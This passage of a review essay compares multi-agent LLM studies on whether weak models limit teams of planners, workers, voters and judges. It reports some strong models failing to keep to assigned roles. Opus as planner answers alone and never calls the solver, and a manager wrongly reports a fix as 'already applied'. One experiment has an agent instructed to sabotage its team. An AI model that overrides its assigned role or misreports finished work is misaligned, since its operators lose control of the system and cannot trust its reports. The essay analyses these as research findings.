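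Barrak credits structured handoffs between the agents with large gains, including 36 points for the all-Claude team on PythonIO. Most of those 36 points can't come from the handoffs, because Claude got 54% of these questions right when it worked alone but 96% as planner, before it had received anything from another agent. The prompt or the way of recording answers must have changed as well.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of missing teams by testing all 27 ways to assign three smaller models to the roles of planner, executor and verifier, with three runs on each of 25 tasks. A team using Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role passed 22.7% of its runs. Replacing one member with Gemini 3 Flash changed the pass rate to 26.7% for the planner, 18.7% for the executor and 17.3% for the verifier. Averaged over all the teams, the choice of executor and verifier mattered more than the choice of planner,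 the opposite of Barrak's conclusion. But each of those single swaps changed the number of passes by only three or four in 75 runs, and the ranking of the 27 teams was barely correlated between sets of runs.

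## Planner or worker: where a weak model costs most

Barrak's results suggested that the planner matters most, while those of Kim and colleagues suggested that the executor and the verifier do. In both studies the agents worked in a set order. An orchestrator has more power than a planner in such a chain, because it decides whether the other agents act and what they do. If position matters most, the orchestrator should always get the best model, but if the weakest model holds the team back whatever its position, the developer should upgrade that model first.

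A weak model does the most harm where the job is hard and no other agent can undo its mistakes. In some systems that job belongs to the orchestrator and in others to a sub-agent, so the experiments don't support a general rule that either the planner or the worker needs the stronger model. A strong model can also ruin a team's results as orchestrator if it does the work itself instead of delegating it.

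### A strong manager with a cheap worker

One way to save money is to have a strong model plan and a cheaper one carry out the plan, as in the Claude Code setting that paired Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 4.5. It is unclear how common this is. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, wrote in a blog post that most teams run one model, usually the latest frontier release, at every step, but it cited no survey.

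Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, compares a strong model directing a weaker one to a company, where senior judgement is scarce and junior staff can do most of the execution. Liu tested this setup on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only read and write text, while the worker, GPT-5-mini, had full access to the code. The manager read the bug report, told the worker what to look up in the code, wrote a plan from the worker's reports and reviewed the result.

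| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 directs GPT-5-mini | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini works freely, Sonnet 4.6 reviews | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

Adding Sonnet as a manager raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points, and having Sonnet do all the work instead gave a score 9 points above GPT-5-mini alone. The gap between these results is four tasks, which could easily be chance. But Liu estimates that Sonnet handled only about 6,600 tokens (word fragments) per task as a manager, compared with 30,000 when it did all the work. Most of the manager's value came from directing the worker, since reviewing alone added only two points.

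On 50 of the tasks, Liu also made GPT-5-mini the manager. That team solved 42%, compared with 64% when Sonnet was the manager. The weak manager wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker carried them out. Extra computation can't explain Sonnet's advantage, because the team with the weak manager processed the most text. Liu also concludes that a weak manager is worse than none, but GPT-5-mini alone solved 44%, a difference of only one task.

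The weak manager therefore lowered this team's score by about 22 points. Liu never tested Sonnet as the worker under either manager, so the experiment can't show whether a weak worker would lower the score more or less. Liu also cites a result that points the other way, attributed to Khattab and colleagues, in which teams with weak orchestrators and strong sub-agents beat teams of uniform ability by 31% on certain benchmarks.

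### Workers with an easy job

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied the workers as well as the orchestrator. Their orchestrator sends jobs to three workers, which search the web, write and run Python code, and read files. All the agents run on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion (1.7B) to 32 billion parameters. The main benchmark was GAIA, whose questions often require several web searches or an attached file.

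The table shows the share of GAIA questions the system answered correctly with an 8B orchestrator. In the last column, the orchestrator writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Size of the sub-agents | Orchestrator without explicit reasoning | Orchestrator with explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8B | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32B | 13.3% | 23.6% |

When the orchestrator used reasoning, the size of the sub-agents made almost no difference. The scores were 23.0% and 23.6%, a difference of one question out of 165. Without reasoning, 8B sub-agents got eight more questions right than 1.7B ones, but that gap could also be due to chance. The orchestrator's reasoning had a much clearer effect, raising the number of correct answers from 13 to 38 with 1.7B sub-agents.

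Żywot and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited", because a good plan makes up for weak workers. A simpler explanation is that their workers have an easy job. Each sub-agent receives a short instruction, responds once and returns the result. The team needs the web searcher, since the score falls from 23.0% to 13.3% without it, but much of its value presumably comes from the search engine, which is the same whichever model uses it. Removing an agent shows how much the team needs its role, but measuring how much skill the role takes requires weakening the agent's model. By that measure, the web searcher needed little skill.

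When the orchestrator reasoned, it also called the sub-agents less often, averaging 1.1 calls per question instead of 2.7 across five benchmarks. This gave a small model fewer chances to make a mistake.

Whether the orchestrator needs a large model is less certain. Żywot and colleagues describe the gains from a 32B orchestrator as moderate. When every agent reasoned, the 32B orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on the sub-agents, while an 8B orchestrator with 8B sub-agents scored 24.8%. Having the orchestrator reason before acting clearly helped. In one example, an orchestrator without explicit reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it identified the tool as missing and found the answer with one web search.

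These results also help a developer decide where to add computation, such as reasoning, when every agent runs on the same model, as in AgentChain. With 8B models throughout, reasoning by the orchestrator raised the GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0% and added an average of 0.6 seconds per question across the five benchmarks. Reasoning by the sub-agents raised the score only to 15.8% and added 6.1 seconds. But on MuSiQue, where each answer combines facts from several documents, the two changes helped equally, each raising the score from 11.0% to 14.0%.

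### The same benchmark with a harder job for the worker

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, got nearly the opposite result on GAIA. Their team has a planning agent, a web agent, a file agent and an answer agent. The planning agent receives the question, calls on the others and submits the final answer. Hwang and colleagues gave each role either a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, or a stronger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used 40 GAIA questions without attached files and ran each three times.

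This table shows the scores when the file and answer agents run on the weaker model:

| | Weaker web agent | Stronger web agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker planner** | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| **Stronger planner** | 28.3% | 52.5% |

Upgrading the web agent raised the score by 24 to 27 points, while upgrading the planner raised it by only 4 to 7. With so few questions, the planner's gain could be due to chance, but the web agent's is too large to be chance. Upgrading the answer agent as well didn't help.

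The two studies can both be right because their web agents do different jobs. In Żywot and colleagues' system, the web searcher handles one request at a time, and the orchestrator decides what to look up next. In Hwang and colleagues' system, the web agent can take up to 50 steps on its own, and it processed between half and three-quarters of the text that the agent team read. The hard part is often deciding what to try after a search has failed. In one of Żywot and colleagues' examples, three searches found nothing before a reworded query identified the band in the question. The orchestrator makes that decision in their system, while the web agent makes it in Hwang and colleagues' system. In each system, the better model or the extra reasoning helped most in the role that makes this decision.

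A developer therefore can't tell from a role's name how good a model the role needs. A "planner" may break a problem into parts and decide every search, or it may do little more than pass a question on.

### A chair that cannot run the team

Coordinating this team takes little skill, but a model can still be too weak for it. Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 2B model as the planning, file and answer agents and kept the stronger model as the web agent. The team scored 3.3%, while the stronger model alone scored 51.7% and even the 2B model alone scored 16.7%.

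Failing to finish was a bigger problem than bad plans. In 47 of the 120 sessions the team ran into the 15-minute time limit, and in 61 the chair never submitted an answer. The chair kept starting agents and sending them messages without the required fields. The strong web agent could not fix this, because only the chair could submit an answer.

With the same strong web agent, the team scored 3.3% under the 2B chair, 48.3% under the 30B chair and 52.5% under the 35B one. The first upgrade to the chair's model added 45 points and the second about four. (The step from 2B to 30B also upgraded the file and answer agents, but most of the failures came from the chair.) If the chair is below some minimum capability, the team scores close to zero, and improving the chair beyond that minimum adds little. The chair's model is weaker than the web agent's in both the 2B and 30B teams, so a developer needs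 to know how much the next better model would change in that role, not just which agent is weaker.

Hwang and colleagues mainly studied whether teams can improve themselves. Between rounds of practice, the agents revised their instructions, memories and roles. The researchers tested the team with the 2B chair under twelve combinations of learning method and team rules, and in eleven its score stayed between 0.0% and 5.8%. In the twelfth, a rule made the highest-scoring agent the next chair. The rule first promoted the 2B answer agent and then the strong web agent, after which the team scored 65.8%.

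The new chair handled 118 of the 120 sessions alone, so the weak agents took almost no part, and the result doesn't prove that a strong chair can rescue a weak team. The same model scored 53.3% when it trained alone with the same learning method. Hwang and colleagues attribute gaps like this to what the chair learned while it had teammates. They may be right, but they ran each training process only once, so the gap could also come from chance in training.

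### A planner that does the work itself

*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) presents the most striking evidence against using the strongest model as the planner. It describes a software package that searches for the best model for each role in a system. One test used 199 HotpotQA questions and two roles, a planner and a solver with search tools. Hua and colleagues tried nine models in each role, for 81 pairs.

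The table gives three scores for each model. The first is its accuracy working alone on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second is its HotpotQA score as planner with Claude Opus 4.6 as solver, and the third is its HotpotQA score as solver with the small model Ministral 3 8B as planner.

| Model | Alone on GPQA | As planner, with Opus solving | As solver, with Ministral planning |
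|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.7% | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.2% | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6% | 43.5% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 51.0% | 72.1% | 68.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 55.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.0% | 73.0% | 55.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 36.9% | 74.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.9% | 73.3% | 51.3% |

The best models on GPQA were mostly the worst planners. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly the reverse order. For solvers, the correlation with GPQA is about +0.5, so general ability was a fair guide to how well a model did as a solver, though Claude Haiku 4.5 was a large exception.

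According to Hua and colleagues, Opus often answered the question itself instead of passing it to the solver, so the system never used its search tools. In seven of the nine pairs with Opus as planner, it never called the solver, so the choice of solver made no difference, and all nine pairs scored about 32%. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, which Hua and colleagues describe as exact match, because that would also penalise a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

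The result shows that Opus didn't keep to its role as planner in this system. It doesn't show that Ministral plans better than Opus, because a planner that simply forwards every question to Opus would probably do well here. Hua and colleagues report no score for Opus with the search tools and no planner. They also didn't test the obvious remedy of stopping Opus from answering while it is the planner.

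#### Two figures for the same pair

Other material about the package gives a very different score for Opus in both roles. *AgentOpt*'s download page on PyPI lists a score of about 73% and a cost of $2.71. DAPLab's post about the package repeats both numbers and puts Ministral with Opus at 74.8%. Making Opus the planner therefore lowers the score by a point or two if 73% is right, but by more than 40 points if the report's 31.71% is right.

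The lower figure is more likely to be correct. In the report, the Opus pair cost $2.02, while the four best pairs, each with a cheap planner and Opus as solver, cost between $2.64 and $2.79. The $2.71 on the package's page falls within that range, so the 73% may come from one of those pairs.

The post also contains indirect evidence for the lower figure. DAPLab asked a language model to predict the best pair, and the predicted pairs averaged only 34% on HotpotQA. DAPLab explains that the model couldn't predict that Ministral would outperform Opus as a planner. The low average would make sense if pairs with Opus as planner also scored about 32% in the post's data.

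Still, several other numbers changed between the post and the report. Opus's GPQA score, for example, fell from 80.3% to 74.75%, so the researchers may have repeated or rescored some experiments. None of these sources explains the change.

#### Other strong models that would not delegate

Liu had a similar problem with a manager. In early versions of the system, the manager could read the code itself. It would open a file, decide that the fix was "already applied" and stop investigating. Those versions solved zero or one of five test tasks. When the manager lost access to the code, it had to send the worker to look, and the system solved two tasks. It solved three once the manager could also ask for more information. Five tasks is a very small sample, but the manager's behavior closely resembles Opus's. Liu suggests that delegating goes against models' training, because developers train them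 to do whole tasks themselves.

A strong planner may also have done too much of the work itself in one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments. They tested a team of a planner, a developer and four readers on LoCoBench, a set of tasks on large codebases. The team succeeded on 80.5% of the tasks when only the developer used the stronger model, but on 63.0% when every role did. The stronger model alone succeeded on 73.1%. The all-strong team started fewer agents per session, sent a quarter as many messages and ran out of time in 23% of sessions instead of 5%.

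The hardware could explain some of this. The all-strong team ran on one graphics processor, while the mixed team split its work between two, so the all-strong team may have spent more time waiting. But the result was similar with Mistral models, where the all-strong team also had two processors. The mixed team succeeded on 78.5% of the tasks and the all-strong team on 55.2%.

These teams did better with weaker models as planner and readers. This counts against the weak-link principle, which implies that upgrading the weaker members should help or at worst make no difference.

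### Whose mistakes can another agent repair?

In the two worst failures, those of the 2B chair and of Opus as planner, the orchestrator alone decided whether to use the other agents and could end the run without a usable answer. The strong agent further down could not repair a mistake that never reached it, so the repair stage in the earlier arithmetic works only if the task gets that far.

A worker that gets the task can make up for some of the manager's mistakes if its instructions allow it. Liu compared three ways of instructing GPT-5-mini, the worker, on 50 tasks with Sonnet as the manager. When the worker had to follow Sonnet's plan exactly, the team solved 26 tasks and failed to produce a valid code change on eight. When the worker could always use its own judgement, the team solved 27. When it could use its judgement on the first attempt but had to follow later corrections exactly,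 the team solved 32 and always produced a valid change. In one case the worker added a setting that was missing from the plan and that the manager couldn't have known about from the reports.

The numbers are small, and Liu warns that identical runs can give different results. But they suggest that part of the loss in performance that seems to come from a weak planner comes from forbidding the worker to depart from the plan. A developer could reduce that loss by rewriting the worker's instructions, without paying for a better model in either role.

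Repair can also go in the other direction, with a reviewer catching a worker's mistakes. Hua and colleagues tested pairs of models on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions. One model answers, and a critic can send the answer back up to three times. With Opus answering, the choice of critic changed the score by less than three points, since there were few mistakes to catch. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, answering, the score was 89.7% with Opus as critic and about 30 points lower, at 59.3%, with the weaker Qwen3 32B.

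This result complicates any method that gives each role a single weight, because how much the critic matters depends on which model is answering. The developer would have to change the weights whenever they replaced either model.

### Testing a model in its role

If general ability is a poor guide to how well a model fills a role, the developer has to test it in that role, with the other agents in place. Most experiments so far cover only some of the possible combinations. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) tested a much fuller set on a system that manages energy use in buildings, with an orchestrator and 11 specialist agents. They ran 53 test cases with 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist models and three ways of organising the work, or 3,975 runs in total. They separately scored the plan, the choice of agent, the choice of tool and the details passed to the tool. This design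 can show whether a small model fails at planning or at execution. But with 53 cases per combination, each case changes a score by almost two percentage points, so small differences between pairings wouldn't mean much.

Testing every combination gets expensive, since nine models in three roles make 729 combinations. Hua and colleagues found that a developer doesn't have to test them all in full. Their best search method tries each pair of models on a few questions, then tests the promising pairs further. On HotpotQA, it used a fifth of the evaluations and cut the cost of the search from about $52 to $12. The pairs it found averaged 73.5%, compared with 74.3% for the best pair.

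Choosing models from their descriptions was much less reliable. When Hua and colleagues asked a strong language model to pick the pair this way, its choices averaged 34.1% on HotpotQA. The same method found the best model on GPQA, where a single model does everything and performance depends on general ability.

WORC's predictor has an advantage over this method because it learns from trial runs instead of descriptions. But EvalAgent might well have scored Opus's direct answers highly, which could have given the planner a high weight. WORC would then have sent most of the extra attempts to a solver that never ran.

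## Weak members in teams that vote, debate or choose

The planners and workers above divided a task. In other teams, every agent answers the whole question and the system turns their answers into one. Premise 2 covers these teams too, since it includes the claim that the least reliable agent can spoil a vote. Bian and colleagues object that majority voting gives an unreliable agent the same weight as the others.

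That is a fair description of voting, but a poor answer doesn't have the same effect on the result under every method.

### How much a poor answer counts

Suppose three agents each answer the whole cinema question. One gives the correct answer, $945. The other two assume a full refund and answer $810.

With two of the three agents wrong, a majority vote returns $810. If only one had made the mistake, the vote would have returned the correct answer, $945. An average includes every agent's answer, so it is wrong in both cases, giving $855 with two wrong agents and $900 with one. A model does something similar to averaging when it merges three rankings or three essays into one, though nobody would average answers to an arithmetic problem.

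In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and may change their own before a final vote. The agent with $945 might point out the half refund and persuade the other two, or it might give in to them. A judge instead keeps one answer and drops the rest, which is how AgentChain's VoteAgent works. If the judge picks $945, it doesn't matter how wrong the other answers were.

### Teams that outweigh their expert

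The best evidence that weak members spoil a consensus comes from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, published in February 2026. Pappu and colleagues put four agents in a discussion without assigning roles or a leader. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds in random speaking order and answered again. The majority final answer became the team's answer.

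Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, and the information that all members share points to the wrong ranking. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the information needed to do well and the other three nothing extra. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the other three were weak mainly because they lacked information, not because they had a worse model.

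The table shows the average error, where a ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items are out of position. A random ranking would average an error of about 75 with 15 items and 5 with four candidates.

| Task | Expert alone | One expert, team not told who | One expert, team told who | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
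| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The last column matters most for premise 2. Four experts together did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did little harm. Replacing three of the four with uninformed agents raised the error by more than half on every task, even when the team knew who the expert was. The four-expert figures come from only nine runs per task, but the differences are large. So when a team has to agree on one ranking, weak members can make it perform much worse than its best member would alone.

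On Student Body President, teams that didn't know who the expert was did no better than a random ranking. (The paper also prints a gap for this task that implies an error of about 5.2 instead of 6.1, but that is no better than random either.)

Pappu and colleagues blame compromise. They had Gemini 3 Pro label the turns in which agents disagreed with the expert, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits would regulate temperature. Another agent agreed that the expert had a point but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

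On two of the three tasks, teams fell further behind the expert when non-experts proposed a middle position more often (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and stayed closer when non-experts deferred more often. On the third, Lost at Sea, the correlations were too weak to mean much. Even on the first two tasks, the correlations don't prove that compromising made teams do worse, because a team whose members start further apart has more to compromise about and probably also more room for error.

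Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that larger teams did worse relative to their expert, an effect they call "expertise dilution". But each team had one expert, so the share of non-experts also grew with team size, from a half to seven-eighths. The experiment can't show whether an eight-agent team with four experts would have had the same problem.

The pull towards the middle also limits the damage one bad member can do. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one of four agents the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's results barely got worse, although the researchers ran each condition only three times. If the worst member set the limit, the results should have fallen sharply. Three uninformed agents did much more damage to a team with one expert. In both cases, the result stayed close to the majority's view.

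### Does it help to name the expert?

In the ranking tasks, naming the expert made no difference for NASA Moon Survival, very little for Lost at Sea and somewhat more for Student Body President. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to the studies that Pappu and colleagues cite.

The wording of the instruction mattered, however. A prompt found by automatic search reduced the team's error on NASA Moon Survival from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone scored 13.6, so the new prompt removed two-thirds of the gap, although Pappu and colleagues conclude that the wording isn't the bottleneck. The prompt described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy, which leaves the team little reason to discuss the task.

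They also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, including SimpleQA (short factual questions) and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). For each question, the expert was a model that had answered it correctly, or the best model overall if none had. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | HLE | MATH-500 |
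|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 |
| Discussion, expert not named | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Discussion, expert named | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

The simple vote did worse than the best single model on every benchmark. On HLE, GPT-5 alone got 29% right, its three teammates got between 12.5% and 15%, and the vote got 14%. As in the earlier arithmetic, the weak voters outnumbered the strong one. Discussion recovered almost all of the loss, apparently because agents that would otherwise have voted against GPT-5 switched to its answers.

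The paper's main figure, that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, compares them with a hypothetical team that always follows whichever member is right (the last row), rather than with the best single model. Luck inflates the hypothetical team's score. GPQA questions have four options, so four agents guessing at random would include at least one right answer 68% of the time. Compared with the best single model, teams without a named expert lost two points or less on four benchmarks. The exception was MATH-500, where they lost 10.5 points and two of the four members could solve little more than a third of the problems alone.

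The abstract's figure of losses up to 41.1% comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although the abstract says they did. When Pappu and colleagues named the expert, the largest shortfall was 24%, and the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Naming the expert closed about 80% of the gap to the last row on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500, 55% on GPQA, 41% on HLE and none of it on MMLU Pro.

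No real system could name the expert this way, because choosing it required the answer key. One prompt, apparently the one for SimpleQA, even told the agents that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. Still, the results suggest that a team can often ignore its weak members' answers if it has a reliable signal about which ones to ignore.

### How good the judge has to be

A judge can provide such a signal. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) argues that the quality of the judge determines whether a team should include weaker models. The paper tries to explain why mixing different models improves results in some studies, while several copies of the best model do better in others.

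Let *M* be the average quality of the team's answers and *O* the average quality of the best answer available on each task. The judge's quality *s* is how far it gets from *M* to *O*. A judge that picks at random has *s* = 0, and one that always finds the best answer has *s* = 1. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

*Q* = *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*

Now compare this with a team made up of copies of the best model, which has average quality *μ*. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that the copies all give roughly the same answer, so the judge can't improve on *μ*. The mixed team is then better if *s* is above the threshold

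*s*\* = (*μ* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

and worse if *s* is below it. For the earlier team of agents that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with independent errors, *M* is 70%, *O* is 98.4% and *μ* is 90%. The threshold is 20/28.4, or about 0.70. If one of the weak agents gets worse and is right only 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.81. The weaker member therefore demands a better judge. With a perfect judge, though, it lowers the team's success rate by only 1.2 points, to 97.2%.

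The equation for *Q* just rearranges the definition of *s*, so the argument depends on other assumptions. One is that *s* stays the same when the team changes. But a judge may find it easier to reject a terrible answer than to choose between two good ones, in which case *s* depends on the team as well as the judge.

The assumption about copies is more questionable. If three copies of the 90% agent failed independently, at least one would be right 99.9% of the time. The mixed team would then be worse than the copies for any value of *s*, so there would be no threshold.

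### The same answers, chosen or merged

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested five arrangements on 42 tasks, for 210 runs. The tasks covered coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. Each team had three agents. Three judge models compared the team's final output with that of a single Claude Opus run, so a 50% win rate means the team was no better than Opus alone.

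The same three judges also chose the outputs in the teams that used a judge. That favours those teams, because a judge is likely to rate its own choice highly. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with other models. The last column uses two of these models and leaves out a third, which scored nearly every comparison as a tie.

| Team | How it reached one output | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
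|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges choose | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges choose | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote for one output | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merges the outputs | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The same team of Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini beat Opus when judges chose the output, tied with it when the agents voted and lost badly when Sonnet merged the outputs. With independent judges, the first advantage shrank from 31 points above parity to 11, but the order remained almost the same. The merged outputs may have suffered partly because Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, wrote them. Because the experiment compared the team only with Opus, it can't show whether using judges was better than using GPT-5.4 or Gemini every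 time.

The most surprising result is in the top row, where replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku, a much weaker model, raised the win rate by 12 points and cut the cost by 60%. The independent judges found nearly the same difference in win rate. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a poor answer makes the best one easier to recognise.

They label this finding exploratory because they hadn't preregistered the comparison (committed to it before seeing the data). The swap also changed two things at once, since it made the team weaker and gave it a second Anthropic model.

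The paper's explanation is possible but needs evidence. Both teams included Opus and Gemini, so Haiku could help only by writing the best answer itself or by making the judges choose better among the others. For example, the judges may often have picked GPT-5.4's answer when Opus's or Gemini's was better. The paper doesn't report how often the judges chose each model's answer, which would help distinguish these possibilities. Even if the benefit disappears when the experiment is repeated, these results give no sign that the weakest member held the team back.

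The result for the three copies of Opus is also odd. The independent judges compared these outputs 756 times and called a tie every time, although the tasks included poems and stories and the model's settings allowed random variation. Maryanskyy and colleagues think this supports their assumption that copies give a judge nothing to choose from. But a fault that stored one output and reused it would produce the same pattern, and repeated attempts by one model clearly do differ on software repair.

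### Weak attempts with a checker

*Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, May 2026) examines when a committee of weak attempts can match a much stronger model. It is the first version of the paper on amplifying weak models that supplied the software repair results above.

As with resampling, at least one attempt has to be right and something has to recognise it, and these are separate requirements. For example, if nine of ten buttons open a door and the tenth sets off an alarm, a model that picks buttons at random is right 90% of the time. But its picks don't depend on which button sets off the alarm, so a judge that sees only the picks can't learn which button to reject, however many picks it sees. The judge needs information from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows the wiring.

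For tasks with several steps, each correct step must also bring the solution closer. Under some independence assumptions, the chance of failure is then at most

*L* × (*B* + *R* + *k*² e^(−*βm* − 2*rσ*²))

Here *L* is the maximum number of steps. *B* is the chance of a blind spot, a case where the model would never propose a useful step, and *R* is the chance that it could propose one but doesn't in *k* attempts. The last term covers errors in choosing among the attempts. A critic checks each attempt *m* times and rejects a bad one with probability *β* each time, while a comparer judges each pair *r* times and prefers the good attempt with probability ½ + *σ*. More checking shrinks the last term even if each check is only slightly better than chance, but it doesn't reduce *B*.

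The formula shows which failures extra checking can fix, but it is too loose to predict results. The software repair experiment used eight attempts, five checks and five comparisons. If a critic caught 30% of bad attempts and a comparer were right 70% of the time, the formula's last term alone would be well above 1, so the formula would guarantee nothing. *Agentic Systems as Boosting* (Galanti, 2026), a plain-language account by one of the researchers, says that the bounds can be loose.

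In that experiment, choosing among the attempts raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 67.0% to 76.4%, the same score that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking each reached alone. The committee beat GPT-5.4 mini (73.0%) but not the full GPT-5.4 (78.2%) or Claude Opus 4.7 (82.0%). Its gain is 9.4 points from the 67.0% baseline, but 6.6 points from the comparison figure for nano alone, which is 69.8%.

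The checker was weaker than the theory might suggest. GPT-5.4 nano itself read the bug report and the proposed code changes, without running any tests, and judged the changes first one at a time and then in pairs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same change won both times, to guard against a bias toward whichever came first. The one-at-a-time checks alone reached 72.0%, the comparisons alone 75.8% and the two together 76.4%.

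So a weak model can judge its own attempts well enough to match a stronger one, at least on this task. But in the later version of the paper, a setup with three comparisons per pair cost $1.10 per task, compared with $1.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, though the two costs come from different settings.

That version also compares voting with choosing on the same attempts. The small model Qwen2.5-3B solved 48.8% of a set of hard MATH problems in one attempt. A majority vote over eight attempts solved 58.6%, and a judge that compared the attempts in pairs solved 71.2%. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 75.0% of the problems. The same wrong answers therefore lowered the score much less when a judge could discard them. However, the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller but newer model that may be better at mathematics, so it could have gained some of its lead over voting by solving the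 problems itself.

A bad judge can miss a correct answer that the team has already produced. When Gemma-4-31B wrote the software repairs, at least one of its eight attempts was right on 74.8% of tasks, but the judge chose a correct one on only 61.0%. A rule that chose the attempt most similar to the others reached 62.6%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that a judge with the wrong preferences can do worse than no judge.

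### When a team can discard the answer

A weak member harms a team that must use its answer or average it in, but does little harm if the team has a way to recognise and discard poor answers. The uninformed agents in the Moon task harmed their team because it had to agree on one ranking. In software repair, a failed attempt wastes only the computation spent on it, provided that a better attempt exists and the judge picks it.

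Voting lies in between, because it discards a poor answer only when most of the other voters agree on a better one. It therefore protects a team from one bad member but not from a weak majority.

The same condition helps explain why WORC can work in a chain. When a step has extra attempts and a judge to choose among them, the chain can drop a poor output before the next agent builds on it.

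## Telling a weak agent from a bad arrangement

A system can give wrong answers even when every agent does its own step well. Suppose the second agent in the cinema example correctly works out that 30 buyers get half their money back, but writes only "30 tickets refunded" in its notes. The third agent then plans to subtract 30 full refunds, and the answer comes out $135 too low. A better model in the third role wouldn't help, because the notes leave out that the refunds were for half the price.

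A pipeline may fail too often for at least three reasons. One agent may do its step badly, a handoff between agents may lose information, or the division of labour may not suit the task, as when four agents share a calculation that one could do in a single pass. The weak-link principle covers only the first of these, and extra attempts may do little about the other two.

Handoffs can fail by passing on too little or too much. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In a mathematics debate, one solver had the right answer, 55, but the summariser reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round that solver changed its answer to 28. In a programming team, other agents raised so many unnecessary special cases that the coder failed the task.

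### Losing information between agents

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs by planting information and tracking how far it travelled. Of its 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software), 232 measure information loss between agents. In each of these, one agent receives a unique identifier, such as the name of a data source, that the others should pass on word for word. The score is how deep into the team the identifier gets, as a share of the team's full depth.

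The tasks use five layouts. In a linear chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a branching tree, one agent feeds several others. In a converging layout, several agents feed one, which has to merge their messages. In a fully connected team, every agent can communicate with every other agent. The remaining tasks have custom layouts.

With GPT-4.1 mini in every role, the score was between 96% and 100% in fully connected and custom layouts, 78% in branching trees and 50% in converging ones. Across the four models that Mazumder and colleagues tested, the layout explained between 7% and 40% of the variance in the score. They consider this comparable to the effect of the choice of model. Average scores ranged from 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

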